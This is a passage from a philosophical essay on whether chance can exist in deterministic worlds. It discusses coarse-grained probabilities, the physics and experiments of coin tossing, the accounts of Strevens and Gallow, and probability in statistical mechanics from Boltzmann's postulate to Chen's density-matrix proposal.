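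List and Pivato reply that people's reasons for using a level do not affect the facts about it. An observer may write down L and R only because of poor eyesight, but the complete L/R record still leaves the next letter open. People also have reasons besides ignorance for using coarse descriptions. When dye spreads through a tank of water, each dye particle follows a complicated path, while the density of the dye follows a fairly simple equation. Even someone who could track every particle would usually prefer the equation. Werndl similarly argues that such probabilities are epistemic only in the sense that they are relative to a level.

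This reply works for any level, which creates a new problem. If chance can be relative to particles, genes or large-scale facts, it could also be relative to what one person knows, and then chance would be no different from credence. Emery imagines a physicist called Sally who sends silver atoms through a set of magnets and finds that most go up. If someone secretly turns the magnets upside down, the next atom will probably go down, but it still has a high probability of going up relative to what Sally knows.

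Emery rules out "Sally-chance" by requiring chances to explain frequencies. Sally's beliefs cannot explain what the atoms do, whereas the high probability of melting explains why ice cubes in lukewarm water keep melting. One could instead explain the melting by saying that every ice cube so far began in an ordinary exact state. Emery replies that a chance only has to explain the frequencies, not be the best explanation of them, and that the rival explanation gives no reason to expect the next ice cube to begin in an ordinary state. Incompatibilists can still say that the probability merely summarises how common such states are. Emery's criterion therefore separates chance from private belief, but someone who denies that coarse probabilities explain anything will not accept it.

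On Handfield and Wilson's account, there is a different chance for each suitable body of evidence, namely the credence that a reasonable person would have given that evidence and the true theory of chance. Relative to the record L, R, the third letter has a chance of 1/2 of being L, but relative to x = 0.3, it has a chance of one. When people talk about "the chance", the context determines which evidence counts, and this is usually evidence that somebody could have. This account fits ordinary speech well, since a gambler can say that a coin has a chance of one half without first ruling out determinism. But it is very close to Lewis's counterfeit chance, which depended on what people could feasibly discover. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether such a number should be called a chance.

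### Someone who knows the exact state

Anyone who learns that x is 0.3 should be certain that the third letter is L, and no longer give it a probability of one half. A critic can conclude that one half was only a guide for people who knew too little. Glynn's amended link between chance and credence does not cover this case, because it applies to people who know the laws of only one level. Glynn admits that someone who knew all the laws and the entire past of a deterministic world should plausibly follow the chance at the level of particles. Handfield and Wilson hold more generally that finer chances override coarser ones for anyone who knows both.

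The critic's conclusion does not follow immediately. Someone who knows the labyrinth walker's chance at 11:30 should stop relying on the chance at 11:00, but the chance at 11:00 was still 42%. The comparison is imperfect because the walker's chance changed with turns taken after 11:00, whereas x already has its exact value when the observer gives L a probability of one half. An incompatibilist can therefore insist that the chance at a given time is the probability that someone who knew everything up to that time would assign.

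List and Pivato reject the question itself. They say that asking for the chance of a letter given an exact number is a category mistake that mixes two levels, because the probabilities at the coarser level apply only to letters. This reply is weak, because "What is the third letter if x is 0.3?" is a meaningful question with a clear answer. List and Pivato themselves represent each coarse state as a group of exact states, so the two descriptions are precisely connected. If the coarser probabilities don't cover the question, that shows only that they leave something out.

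They also argue that a critic who calls all coarse probabilities epistemic cannot distinguish between dice that the gambler is about to throw and dice behind a screen. But the critic can reply that information about past throws would remove our ignorance of the dice behind the screen and not of the dice about to be thrown. The objection from exact knowledge therefore remains for anyone who thinks that chance must be the best possible guide to belief at a given time. It has little force against those who only require chance to be the best guide at a certain level of description. For coins and peas, that is the only guide anyone has.

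### Why one half

Branching shows that the next letter could be L or R, but not how probable each is. If every record is possible, giving L a chance of 1/3 at every step neither excludes any record nor allows a new one. List and Pivato acknowledge that many assignments of chances fit the same branching histories. They think one half is the most natural because it stays the same when the two letters are swapped, but they need only show that some assignment between zero and one can satisfy the links.

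Being able to swap the letters does not justify a probability of one half, since the sides of a bent coin can be relabelled too. The calculation for the doubling rule gave one half only because it used an even spread of x between 0 and 1. Some uneven spreads give L a chance of 1/3 at every step. Some starting numbers also produce records that do not look random. From 1/3, the record is L, R, L, R for ever, and from 0.3 it repeats R, L, L, R after the first letter. An even spread gives all such numbers together a probability of zero, but the branching does not rule them out.

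The same problem arises where the laws are indeterministic. Emery notes that indeterminism yields no chances unless events also form the right patterns, and Norton's dome has many possible futures but no probabilities for them. The coarser level therefore also needs a source for its probabilities. Glynn suggests a rule that assigns to each coarse state a spread of probability over the exact states that could underlie it. Glynn thinks an even spread might fit a world like ours best, but allows scientists to adjust it to match observed frequencies.

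The chance that Tom has round green peas depends both on the existence of a genetic level and on how often the exact arrangements that lead to such peas occur when people cross plants like Jim and Jill. Mendel could not examine those arrangements, but he counted the peas from his two-trait crosses and found ratios close to 9:3:3:1, in which three peas in sixteen are round and green.

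## Coin tosses and other deterministic gambling devices

Coin tosses and roulette wheels are simple enough for physicists to calculate which starting conditions lead to which outcomes, something nobody could do for Mendel's peas. For a coin, almost any smooth distribution of starting conditions gives heads nearly the same probability. Philosophers call this approach the method of arbitrary functions, because the function that describes the distribution can be almost anything. Johannes von Kries had the idea in 1886, Henri Poincaré worked it out for roulette, Eberhard Hopf developed it in the 1930s, and Joseph Keller applied it to coins in 1986.

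### Thin strips of heads and tails

Keller's coin has no thickness, spins end over end at a steady rate, meets no air resistance and does not bounce. Suppose someone throws it upwards at speed U, spinning f times a second, and catches it at the height it started from. Gravity brings it back after 2U/g seconds, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared, so it makes

f × 2U/g

turns in the air. If this number is within a quarter of a whole number, the side that started up ends up on top. Otherwise the other side does.

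A coin tossed upward at 2.4 metres per second, starting heads up and spinning 38 times a second, climbs about 30 centimetres, flies for 0.49 seconds and turns 18.6 times, so it lands tails. At the same upward speed, spins of 37.3 to 38.3 turns a second give tails, 38.3 to 39.3 give heads, and 39.3 to 40.4 give tails again. Each range is about one turn a second wide, so a change of roughly 3% in the spin moves the coin from the middle of one range to the middle of the next and reverses the result. A 3% change in the upward speed does the same.

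People do not toss coins that precisely. In *Can One Hear the Fate of a Coin*, a self-described clumsy amateur measured his own tosses of US quarters at 55 turns a second, give or take 10. For a coin in the air for half a second, that range covers about twenty strips.

Suppose someone aims for 38 turns a second and the actual spin varies around this value along a bell curve. If the typical deviation is half a turn a second, most of the curve lies over one tails strip, so the probability of heads is only about 34%. If the typical deviation is one turn a second, the probability is 49.5%. At two turns a second, it differs from one half by less than one part in a hundred million. The shape of the curve hardly matters once it covers many strips, because a smooth curve is almost as high over each heads strip as over the tails strip beside it.

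Roulette works in the same way. A wheel with 36 pockets, alternately red and black, might start at one turn a second, slow steadily, and make six turns before stopping after 12 seconds. If it had started 0.25% faster, it would have stopped one pocket further on and shown the other colour.

This greatly reduces the problem of the cube factory, where ignorance did not determine whether to spread the probability evenly over lengths or volumes. For the coin, spreading it evenly over the spin or over the square of the spin gives almost the same result. The physics of the device still matters. Mahadevan and Yong (2011), in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss*, ask how thick a coin must be to land on its edge a third of the time. John von Neumann is said to have answered at once that its thickness should be 0.354 of its diameter, which is right if every orientation in space is equally probable.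 But a coin that spins end over end can reach only the orientations on one circle, so its thickness should be 0.577 of its diameter.

The word "arbitrary" is an exaggeration, because a spread of starts with a spike over every tails strip and nothing over the heads strips gives heads a probability of zero. Mathematicians have tried to get around this by taking limits. As the upward speed and spin of Keller's coin increase without limit, the strips become so thin that the probability of heads approaches one half for any spread with a definite density. Hopf proved something similar for a wheel whose friction shrinks towards zero. But no real toss or spin reaches these limits. *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, adds that a roulette wheel spinning close to the speed of light would set off a thermonuclear reaction long before it showed red or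 black. For real devices, the method must assume that the starts are smoothly spread.

### The side that started up

In 2007 Persi Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery extended Keller's analysis to coins that wobble, as real coins do, and predicted that a tossed coin is slightly more likely to land the same way up as it started.

Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains the result with an arrow that sticks straight out of the heads face. If the coin spins perfectly end over end, the arrow swings through a vertical circle and points upwards half the time. But a thumb usually also gives the coin a little spin like that of a frisbee. The arrow then circles around a tilted axis, which stays fixed while the coin is in the air. Let ψ be the angle between the arrow and this axis. If the coin starts heads up, heads is on top whenever

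cos²ψ + sin²ψ × cos θ

is greater than zero, where θ runs from 0 to 360 degrees on each trip around the circle. The part that does not depend on θ, cos²ψ, is never negative, and it tips the balance towards the starting side. At an angle of 60 degrees, heads is on top for about 61% of each trip. At 80 degrees the figure is 51.0%, at 85 degrees it is 50.2%, and only at 90 degrees is it exactly one half. Below 45 degrees, the coin never turns over at all.

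The fraction of time the coin spends heads up becomes the probability of heads in the same way as before. The coin goes around the circle many times, and small differences in the launch change where on the circle it is when caught, so a smooth spread of launches covers the circle almost evenly. Throwing harder makes the coverage more even but does not remove the bias, as NJIT's *Classical Mechanics and Rigid Body Motions* points out. Diaconis told Science News that "you can't toss a coin fairly", however vigorous the throw.

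The coin's rate of spin and upward speed hardly affect the probability that it lands with its starting side up, but the angle of its spin axis does. If every direction of the axis were equally probable, the starting side would come up about 71% of the time. Diaconis and his colleagues filmed 27 tosses with a high-speed camera, measured how much the coins wobbled, and estimated a probability of about 51%.

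### 350,757 tosses

Su estimates in *Are Coins Fair* that it takes about 250,000 tosses to tell a 51% chance from a 50% chance with any confidence. Famous long records, such as Karl Pearson's 24,000 tosses, do not help because nobody noted which side started up. Janet Larwood always started with heads up and got heads 10,231 times in 20,000 tosses, while Priscilla Ku always started with tails up and got tails 10,014 times in 20,000. Only Larwood's tosses showed a clear bias.

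*Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) reports a much larger test. Forty-eight people tossed coins of 44 kinds a total of 350,757 times, some of them in sessions lasting up to 12 hours. In each sequence of about 100 tosses, they chose the first starting side at random or by an algorithm, then started each later toss from the side on which the coin had just landed. They caught the coins in their hands, repeated any toss they dropped and filmed the sessions.

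The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%. Given the data and a simple statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 50.6% and 50.9% (the 95% credible interval). Without a bias towards the starting side, one would expect about 175,400 such landings, give or take 300, so the excess is about nine times the usual variation. Heads came up 175,421 times, or 50.0%, and the team found no good evidence that any kind of coin favoured one face.

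The tossers' individual rates ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%, and the team estimated that the underlying probabilities typically differ from the average by about 1.6 percentage points. The four people with rates above 53% had each made fewer than 4,000 tosses, and the overall rate without them is 50.6%. The bias also shrank with practice. The team estimated that the rate started at about 51.5% and that some 10,000 tosses, or ten hours' work, may be enough to remove nearly all of the bias. Practice may make people wobble the coin less, which would fit the model, but Bartoš and colleagues could not rule out tiredness or boredom as the explanation. The evidence for the cause of the bias is weaker than the evidence for the bias itself, because the tossers knew what the experiment was testing and the videos were too poor to show whether the people with the most wobble had the most bias.

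On the usual classical model, the launch and the catch together fixed the result of every one of these tosses. Yet the coins landed on their starting side at close to the rate that Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery had predicted in 2007, which was above one half. Someone who gave the two faces equal probabilities, because nothing seemed to favour either, would have lost money to someone who had read the 2007 paper. Bartoš and colleagues calculate that a gambler who always bets a dollar on the starting side, at even odds, would gain about 19 dollars in 1,000 tosses. If nobody can see the starting side, the gambler has no such advantage, and the right probability for heads is again one half.

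These numbers describe coins together with the way people throw them. Harvard engineers built Diaconis a coin-tossing machine, and Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004) reports that a coin launched in exactly the same way lands in exactly the same way. The machine's starts all fall inside one strip, whereas people's starts are spread over many.

### Strevens's account

A chance compatibilist wants to say that the strips make the chance of heads one half. A chance incompatibilist can accept all the mathematics and reply, as Gallow notes, that the only proper spread puts all the probability on the actual start, so the chance is again zero or one. If the croupier's muscles are as deterministic as the wheel, calling the spread of starts a chance distribution only moves the question from the wheel to the croupier, and perhaps from there back to the initial state of the universe.

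The strips alone do not answer it either, because they describe possible starts, not the ones people make. In *Objective chance*, Hoefer (2016) raises a similar difficulty, which he credits to Bas van Fraassen, for theories that define chance as a proportion of possible worlds. It is unclear why a proportion of possible worlds should indicate how often something happens in the actual one.

Strevens, in *Probability Out Of Determinism*, fills the gap with facts about actual starts that are not themselves probabilities. On his account, a result has probability p if three conditions hold:

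- In every small range of starts, the same share p leads to the result.
- In nearly every long series of actual trials, the starts are smoothly spread.
- The smoothness is robust, which means that it would very likely also hold in trials that people could have made but did not.

If a third of a wheel's equal sections are red, and the colours alternate in a regular pattern, the probability of red is one third. This definition does not depend on the exact spread of speeds, so the probability stays the same even if croupiers spin faster in the morning than in the evening.

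The robustness requirement separates this account from the simple view that probability is actual frequency. Strevens imagines a universe in which people draw 10,000 balls from an urn that is half red and half white, and by a fluke 90% of them are red. On the simple view, the probability of red is 90%, although another 500 draws would most likely produce about half red. By contrast, if someone tossed a coin 500 times this afternoon, or tossed a coin with another face on it, about half the tosses would very likely be heads. Strevens explains this by the physiology of tossing. A human body in almost any state from which it could start a series of tosses would produce a smooth spread of spins.

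The definition appears to use probability again in the words "very likely". Strevens replies that the phrase means "in nearly all of the possible worlds closest to ours". He compares numbers of worlds using the ordinary measures of time and distance, which he argues are not probabilities. He says that people are confident that a new series of tosses would have a smooth spread, without believing in any physical probability distribution over the ways the series might come about. A critic can still object that "nearly all" needs a measure, as "most arrangements" did in Bricmont's defence of Laplace. Strevens needs less from his measure, since it only has to show that smooth spreads vastly outnumber spiky ones.

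The wobbling coin fits the definition less well than Keller's coin, because its share of same-side landings varies between small ranges of starts. The share is 50.2% among starts at an angle of 85 degrees and 51.0% among starts at 80 degrees. One could apply the definition separately to each angle and then average the results, but the average would depend on how often people toss at each angle, which smoothness alone does not determine. Strevens allows for probabilities that come from a distribution over starts, which he calls derived, and the 50.8% seems to be partly of this kind. Actual frequencies therefore matter more for the coin in the experiment than for an ideal wheel.

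### Reasonable starting beliefs

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested that the spread of starting conditions represents somebody's beliefs. People may disagree widely about how fast a croupier will spin the wheel, but as long as nobody's opinion is very precise, the physics of the wheel leads them to nearly the same probability for black. However, Savage's suggestion covers only people who have opinions about spin speeds and know how the wheel works, and most gamblers do neither.

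Myrvold (2010), in *Deterministic Laws and Epistemic Chances*, develops Savage's idea. As Gallow describes the account, it replaces what people actually believe about the starts with what it would be reasonable for them to believe if they knew the physics of the device. A spread with a spike over every black strip would not be reasonable for someone who cannot measure the croupier's spin that finely. Gallow objects that a person may have strong evidence that the wheel will stop on black, such as a tip from someone who usually knows. Whether or not the tip is true, it makes it reasonable to give more weight to the starts that lead to black and to bet accordingly, but it does not change the chance of black.

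Gallow therefore uses the beliefs that would be reasonable before one had any evidence. The chance of heads is the probability that these beliefs give to heads once one adds the correct physics of the toss. The beliefs need not be evenly spread, as long as they do not treat very similar possibilities very differently, for example by strongly favouring a spin of 38.2 turns a second over one of 38.4. With some further assumptions about rational belief, Gallow derives a version of the Principal Principle. A tip about the result, or a precise measurement of the spin, counts as inadmissible evidence.

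For Gallow, the distribution of starting conditions comes from a norm of reasoning. This makes chance partly a matter of ignorance and partly a matter of physics, as Gallow intends. Loewer objects that nobody's beliefs can explain what a physical system does, and Gallow replies that the physics of the toss alone explains the result. A fair coin tossed 1,000 times has a probability of about 95% of landing heads between 470 and 530 times, and the facts about reasonable belief show only that we should have expected such a result.

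This reply leaves out the actual starting conditions, which matter just as much as the physics. Suppose a croupier has trained for years and can stop the wheel on red three times in four. Strevens considers such a trickster and says that the method does not give red a probability of one half, because the speeds are not smoothly spread, although red may have a derived probability of about 0.75. On Gallow's account, the physics of the wheel and the reasonable starting beliefs are the same as for any other croupier, so one half remains a chance of red. Gallow can add that someone who knows about the training has inadmissible evidence and should not rely on that chance. But then the regular behaviour of ordinary croupiers, which makes one half a good guide in casinos, does not help make it the chance.

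The same gap appears with the wobble. Reasonable beliefs without any evidence would hardly concentrate on angles close to 90 degrees, and if they covered all directions of the axis evenly, they would give the starting side a probability of 71%. Gallow could treat the angle as part of the set-up, so that the starting side has a chance of 51.0% in a toss at 80 degrees and 50.2% in a toss at 85 degrees. Either way, the 50.8% in the experiment depends on how people toss coins, which nobody could have worked out from norms of reasoning.

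### One toss

All these accounts work best for long series. A single toss has one spin and one upward speed, which lie in one strip, so anyone who knew them exactly could predict the result.

Strevens assigns a probability to a single toss according to its kind, and he groups tosses by whatever makes their starting conditions smoothly distributed, which for ordinary tosses is the human body. The probability of heads on one toss therefore depends partly on other tosses. Suppose that a hand launches a coin with exactly the speed and spin that Diaconis's machine gives it. The two coins then move in the same way, but heads has a probability of one half for the hand and not for the machine. Schaffer holds that an intrinsically exact repetition must have the same chances. The example is consistent with this if the set-up includes whatever launches the coin, as it plausibly does, because a hand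 and a machine are then different set-ups. But anyone who thinks that the chance must depend on the coin's own motion once it is in the air will not accept this answer.

Gallow's account lets one event have several chances, each relative to a different calculation, though he admits that it is very hard to see the machine's toss as a matter of chance, and that this makes it tempting to say the same of ours. He illustrates the account with a slot machine that computes each number from the one before by a fixed rule and pays out on about one number in a thousand. The owners picked the first number by rolling a die to choose among six candidates, only one of which leads to a payout on the 300th pull. The chance of a payout on that pull is 1/1,000 if calculated from the possible first numbers and 1/6 if calculated from the throw of the die. Gallow accepts both. Under his version of the Principal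 Principle, someone who knows the whole story should bet according to the 1/6, because the story is inadmissible evidence for the other chance.

The coin tosses in the experiment can have several chances in the same way, and someone who could measure the launch precisely enough would not need any of them. Incompatibilists will take this as a sign that they are not really chances. Strevens sets that question aside and asks only what makes scientists' statements about such probabilities true or false. For the coin, a large part of the answer is that launches by hand are spread over many thin strips, which is a physical fact about hands and coins whether or not anyone knows it.

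## Probability in the physics of gases and of the whole universe

A coin toss depends on a handful of quantities, such as the coin's speed, spin and tilt, which a fast camera can record. A litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules, and nobody can record the motion of each one. To explain how gases, liquids and solids behave, physicists therefore combine Newton's deterministic laws with probabilities between zero and one. This branch of physics is called statistical mechanics. Chance compatibilists rely on it more than on any other science, because its probabilities seem to explain ordinary facts such as the melting of ice.

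### Boltzmann's postulate

Suppose that all we know about a gas is that its exact state lies somewhere in a region R of phase space, and let r be a part of R. The rule that Emery calls the Boltzmannian statistical postulate, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, is

P(the state is in r, given that it is in R) = volume of r / volume of R.

Volume here means volume in the 6N-dimensional space of positions and momenta.

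Take N molecules in a box, so few that they hardly affect one another. To find the probability that they are all in the left half, start with one molecule. Requiring it to be on the left halves the range of positions it can have and does not affect its momentum, so it halves the volume. Requiring the same of all N molecules halves the volume N times, and the probability is

2^(−N).

The probability that all the molecules are in the left half of the box is 1/1,024 for ten molecules and about 8 in 10³¹ for 100. Someone who had checked a box of 100 molecules a trillion times a second since the Big Bang, with the molecules randomly rearranged each time, would probably never have seen them all on the left. For a litre of air, the probability written as a decimal has about 7.5 × 10²¹ zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit.

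The same method shows why gases look evenly spread. With 100 molecules, about 96% of the volume belongs to arrangements with 40 to 60 molecules on the left. With a million molecules, more than 99.99% belongs to arrangements with 49.8% to 50.2% on the left.

Boltzmann defined the entropy of a macrostate as a constant, k, times the logarithm of its volume in phase space. Doubling the space open to a gas of N molecules multiplies its phase-space volume by 2^N, which raises the entropy by kN ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics, that the entropy of an isolated system does not fall, then becomes a claim about probability. If someone removes a partition confining a gas to the left half of a box, nearly all possible starting states, measured by phase-space volume, lead to the gas filling the box. But if every molecule happens to be moving almost parallel to the partition, the gas stays on the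 left for a while.

### Newton's laws run backwards too

Newton's laws alone do not make the exceptions improbable. If a gas had spread from the left half of its box to fill the whole box, and the velocity of every molecule were then exactly reversed, each molecule would retrace its path and the gas would gather in the left half again. Before it contracted, the reversed gas would look like any other gas that fills its box. So for every exact state from which a gas expands, there is another from which a gas contracts, and both motions obey Newton's laws.

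The two kinds of state occupy different volumes of phase space. Under Newton's laws, any region of phase space evolves into a region of the same volume. The states that will have every molecule on the left one minute from now therefore fill the same volume as the states that already have every molecule on the left. For 100 molecules, that is 8 parts in 10³¹ of the total. The conclusion that a gas will almost certainly not contract also requires Boltzmann's postulate that volume measures probability.

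The postulate on its own gives badly wrong results about the past. If a glass holds a half-melted ice cube at noon, nearly all the volume of exact states compatible with what we see leads to a smaller ice cube at 12:10. But because the laws also work in reverse, nearly all of that volume also comes from a smaller ice cube at 11:50. We would have to conclude that the ice had probably been forming by itself in lukewarm water.

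In *The Past Hypothesis and the Nature of Physical Laws*, Eddy Keming Chen follows the mathematical physicist Sheldon Goldstein in saying that it is easy to explain why entropy rises towards the future and hard to explain why it was low in the past. The usual answer to the hard part, which David Albert named the Past Hypothesis, is that the universe began in a state of very low entropy. We should then consider only the states compatible with the half-melted ice at noon that could have developed from that beginning, and in nearly all of these the ice cube was larger at 11:50.

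The low-entropy state is harder to describe. Matter in the early universe was spread almost evenly, which in a box of gas would mean high entropy. Physicists think the entropy was still low because the gravitational field was in a very special state, but an exact statement probably has to wait for a quantum theory of gravity. The philosopher John Earman objects that the entropy of the early universe is not well defined. Chen accepts that the details are open and asks what follows if the hypothesis is right.

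### One distribution for the whole universe

Loewer's candidate for the best system, which he and Albert call the Mentaculus, combines the deterministic laws of motion, the Past Hypothesis, and a probability distribution that is uniform by volume over all the exact initial states compatible with that hypothesis.

As with the clock hand, the probability of an event is the share of starting states that lead to it, so the theory gives a probability to every event describable in terms of particles. To find the probability that the ice will have melted by 12:10, one takes the starting states that lead to everything observable up to noon and works out what share of them, by volume, leads to melted ice. Nobody could do this calculation for the whole universe, but the theory implies that it has an answer.

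In *Determinism and Chance*, Loewer uses Lewis's own best-system theory to argue that these probabilities are chances. Lewis scored a probabilistic system partly by its fit, which is the probability it gives to the actual course of events. If a coin lands heads 503 times in 1,000 tosses, a system that gives heads a chance of 0.9 on every toss gives the actual sequence a probability of about 10^(−520), while a system that gives heads a chance of one half gives it about 10^(−301). A chance of 0.503 raises that probability by about 2%, but one half is simpler and fits almost as well. On this theory, chances therefore stay close to frequencies but don't have to equal them.

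Lewis assumed that laws about chance must have the form "if history up to now is such and such, then the chance of this event is x". Loewer sees no reason for this restriction. A distribution over initial states can also be part of the best system, and it does not conflict with the deterministic laws because it concerns only the state in which the universe started.

Loewer also argues that "ice melts in warm water" is a law, though not a fundamental one. We use it to make predictions, and we rely on it when we say that an ice cube still in the freezer would have melted in the glass. It does not follow from the laws of motion alone, because they also allow the reverse. The probability distribution is needed too, and Loewer thinks the distribution must itself be a law, since beliefs cannot turn a regularity into a law.

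This gives Loewer an objection to Jaynes, who would spread probability evenly over the exact states because no information we have favours any of them. Jaynes's probabilities would be the same whatever the actual state was. Even in a world where entropy had fallen throughout history, they would make it overwhelmingly probable that entropy never falls. The best system for such a world would contain a different distribution. A defender of Jaynes could answer that a long record of falling entropy is information too, and that people should revise their starting assumptions to fit it. But then the choice of distribution depends on what the world is like as well as on what people don't know, which is close to what Loewer wanted to show.

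### Ismael's argument

In *Probability in Deterministic Physics*, Ismael argues that any physical theory, deterministic or not, needs a measure over possible states before anyone can use the theory to make predictions or test it against evidence. This broader claim does not depend on Lewis's theory of laws or on anything special about gases.

The argument about prediction starts from the fact that nobody knows the exact state of the universe. Even someone who knew the state of every particle in a laboratory would know only part of it, and many trajectories of the universe are compatible with that part. On some of them a comet destroys the apparatus, and on others all the air gathers in one corner of the room. Physicists ignore these possibilities because they are improbable. The laws of motion cannot justify this, since they only separate possible trajectories from impossible ones.

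Testing a deterministic theory also requires a probability measure over initial states. Suppose two quantities that are unconnected according to a theory rise and fall together in every experiment. This does not contradict the theory, because some contrived initial state would produce the match by coincidence. Scientists still count it as strong evidence against the theory because the theory makes such a coincidence very improbable. When two theories are both consistent with the evidence, scientists favour the one that gives the evidence the higher probability. Without a measure, there would be no probabilities to compare, and almost any theory could survive almost any experiment.

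Ismael uses an imaginary world to illustrate why the laws cannot supply the measure. In this world, a person's country of birth determines the language they speak. Someone who knows this rule, but has no idea where a stranger was born, might divide their belief evenly among the countries. They would then think the stranger as likely to speak Samoan as Chinese. The rule is correct, but the expectation is wrong because far more people are born in China. Likewise, the laws of motion determine where each exact state leads, but we also need to know how systems are distributed among the states.

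On this view, Laplace's intelligence could predict every event and so would never need a probability. But it could not work out from the exact state and the laws how probable it is that a glass of water with ice in it, described only in those terms, will contain no ice an hour later. It could list what happened to every such glass in history, but Ismael holds that these frequencies are evidence for the probability and do not logically determine it.

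This argument is persuasive against the claim that only zero and one make sense under determinism, because without probabilities in between, nobody could have tested Newton's mechanics as scientists did. It is weaker as an argument for chance. Emery points out that rational degrees of belief also seem able to tell us what to expect, but they depend on our evidence and so are not chances in her sense. Ismael can reply that people discover the right measure by observation. If every macrostate had equal weight, for example, entropy should fall about as often as it rises, and it does not. An even spread over energy, instead of over position and momentum, also leads to false predictions. The measure is therefore at least partly a claim about the world, but Ismael deliberately leaves open what kind of fact makes it true.

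### Only one beginning

Winsberg thinks the fundamental problem with calling these probabilities objective is that only one initial state was ever actual. Roman Frigg concluded in 2008 that a distribution over initial states can only reflect our ignorance of which state was actual, since the state itself was not a matter of chance.

Followers of Lewis reply that a chance is part of a summary of what happens and does not need a process that selects one state from many. They are often called Humeans, after David Hume, because they hold that laws and chances are nothing more than the pattern of what happens. Hoefer defends a version of this theory, and Frigg later joined him. The reply is most convincing if the summary covers many things. Ismael avoids the initial state altogether by starting from the probability that a system picked at random from one kind will also be of another kind. The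 universe began only once, but there have been countless glasses of iced water, and how their exact states were distributed is an ordinary fact.

Heather Demarest accepts that the universe began only once, and argues in *The Universe Had One Chance* (2016) that a single chance event produced its initial state and that all other probabilities derive from that event. This makes the distribution over initial states a propensity in Popper's sense. It also concedes a good deal to the incompatibilists, because the laws fix everything after the initial state. A coin tossed today has a probability of one half of landing heads only because of a chance event that ended billions of years ago.

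Demarest claims that we have good evidence for this event. McCoy (2018), in *The Universe Never Had a Chance*, denies that we have any, and considers the account no better than its rivals and in some ways worse. McCoy seems right as far as ordinary observations go. The behaviour of ice and gases supports the distribution, but it supports Loewer's summary just as well as it supports an event that nobody could observe. It is also unclear when the event would have happened, because in general relativity a universe that starts with a Big Bang has a finite age but no first moment, just as there is no smallest positive number.

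### Typical behaviour

Bricmont defended volume as the measure of initial states on the grounds of its symmetry. Goldstein and several colleagues argue that almost any reasonable measure gives the same results for the behaviour that physicists want to explain. They call a behaviour typical if almost all initial states lead to it, and they use the measure only to distinguish "almost all" from "almost none".

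The exact choice of measure matters little for the gas because the states in which every molecule is on the left have such a tiny share of the volume. If another measure gave these states a million times more weight, their share would rise from 8 in 10³¹ to 8 in 10²⁵ for 100 molecules. For a litre of air, the change would remove only six of the 7.5 × 10²¹ zeros after the decimal point. Only a measure designed to favour these states would make them common.

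In *Three Roads to Objective Probability*, Maudlin thinks philosophers have misunderstood this approach by assuming that physicists put the probabilities in at the beginning and get the same ones out at the end. He imagines a planet covered with boxes that have lain undisturbed since the beginning of time, each with a die inside. Physics implies nothing about how many of the dice show a six. After an earthquake tumbles all the boxes, we can expect about a sixth of the dice to show each face. If the dice were loaded, we would expect different proportions. The motion produces these expectations, and the measure on the initial states contributes very little.

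His main example is a Galton board, a sloping board on which balls bounce down through rows of pins, passing each pin on the left or the right. On an endless board, almost every starting position would presumably send a ball to the right at exactly half the pins. This holds for every measure that agrees with ordinary length about which sets of starting positions have size zero. A real board requires some tolerance. With 20,000 rows, all but about one in 100 million starting positions, by length, should lead to between 48% and 52% of passes on the right. With 20 rows, the same one-in-100-million standard rules out no outcome, since even passing every pin on the right happens for about one in a million starting positions.

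The approach gives no probability for what a ball will do at the eighth pin. About half of the starting positions lead it to the right there, so neither result is typical. Maudlin lets people say that the ball has a 50% chance of going right, but only as shorthand for a claim about a large group of similar cases. He thinks science loses nothing by this, because experiments test frequencies and never the probability of a single event. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, uses this idea to define probability as typical long-run frequency, and accepts that other uses of the word need a different account.

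Typicality therefore gives a determinist an objective "one half" but no chance for the individual toss, which a chance incompatibilist could accept. Loewer objects, much as Deutsch does, that "typical" seems to be another word for "probable". The measure has a smaller role here than in the Mentaculus, but we still need a reason to believe that the actual initial state is not one of the exceptions. Maudlin admits that the dynamics cannot guarantee this, and that a world could have the bad luck to start in an exceptional state.

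### An initial state fixed by law

Chen has proposed a theory that needs no probability distribution over initial quantum states. In quantum mechanics, infinitely many wave functions are compatible with the low-entropy beginning, so the quantum version of the Mentaculus again needs a probability distribution over them. When physicists do not know a system's wave function, they often describe the system with a density matrix, which combines many wave functions and gives each a weight. Chen suggests that the universe's real state is a density matrix, with no underlying wave function.

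The obvious candidate for the initial state is then the even mixture of all the wave functions that the Past Hypothesis allows. Chen proposes a law that the universe began in exactly this state. Because the law permits no other initial state, the question of why this one occurred instead of another no longer arises. The even spread remains as a mathematical feature of the actual state, and physicists can use it for the same calculations as before.

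How much probability this removes depends on the version of quantum mechanics. If the universe splits into many worlds, Chen's theory is strongly deterministic and contains no fundamental probabilities. In Bohmian mechanics, the particles could still have started in different places. In theories of spontaneous collapse, the collapses are random. Albert has suggested that they alone would make it improbable for ice to grow in warm water, without any probability distribution over initial states. The many-worlds version is the most striking for determinists, but its defenders still have to explain why the weights of the branches should guide anyone's expectations.

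### Explaining with a summary

Frigg and Schaffer both hold that probabilities only measure how little we know about the exact initial state, and do not explain why ice melts. Lyon (2010), in *Deterministic probability*, argues that the probabilities in statistical mechanics measure something else. If we know that an ice cube has melted, we can rule out every exact initial state from which it would have stayed frozen. Yet the standard explanation of the melting still gives those states a small probability, so that probability cannot measure our ignorance. By contrast, when we express ignorance by saying that an asteroid probably killed the dinosaurs, we give no probability to the dinosaurs having survived.

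Lyon does not think the probabilities are chances either. Statistical mechanics gives some probability to a gas now being in an exact state other than its actual one. Lewis counted all of past history as admissible evidence, and anyone who knew all of history up to now would know the exact state of the gas. This argument does not rely on determinism, and it does not combine history with the laws, the step Hoefer rejected. One possible reply is Emery's point that physics gives little support to a fundamental difference between past and future.

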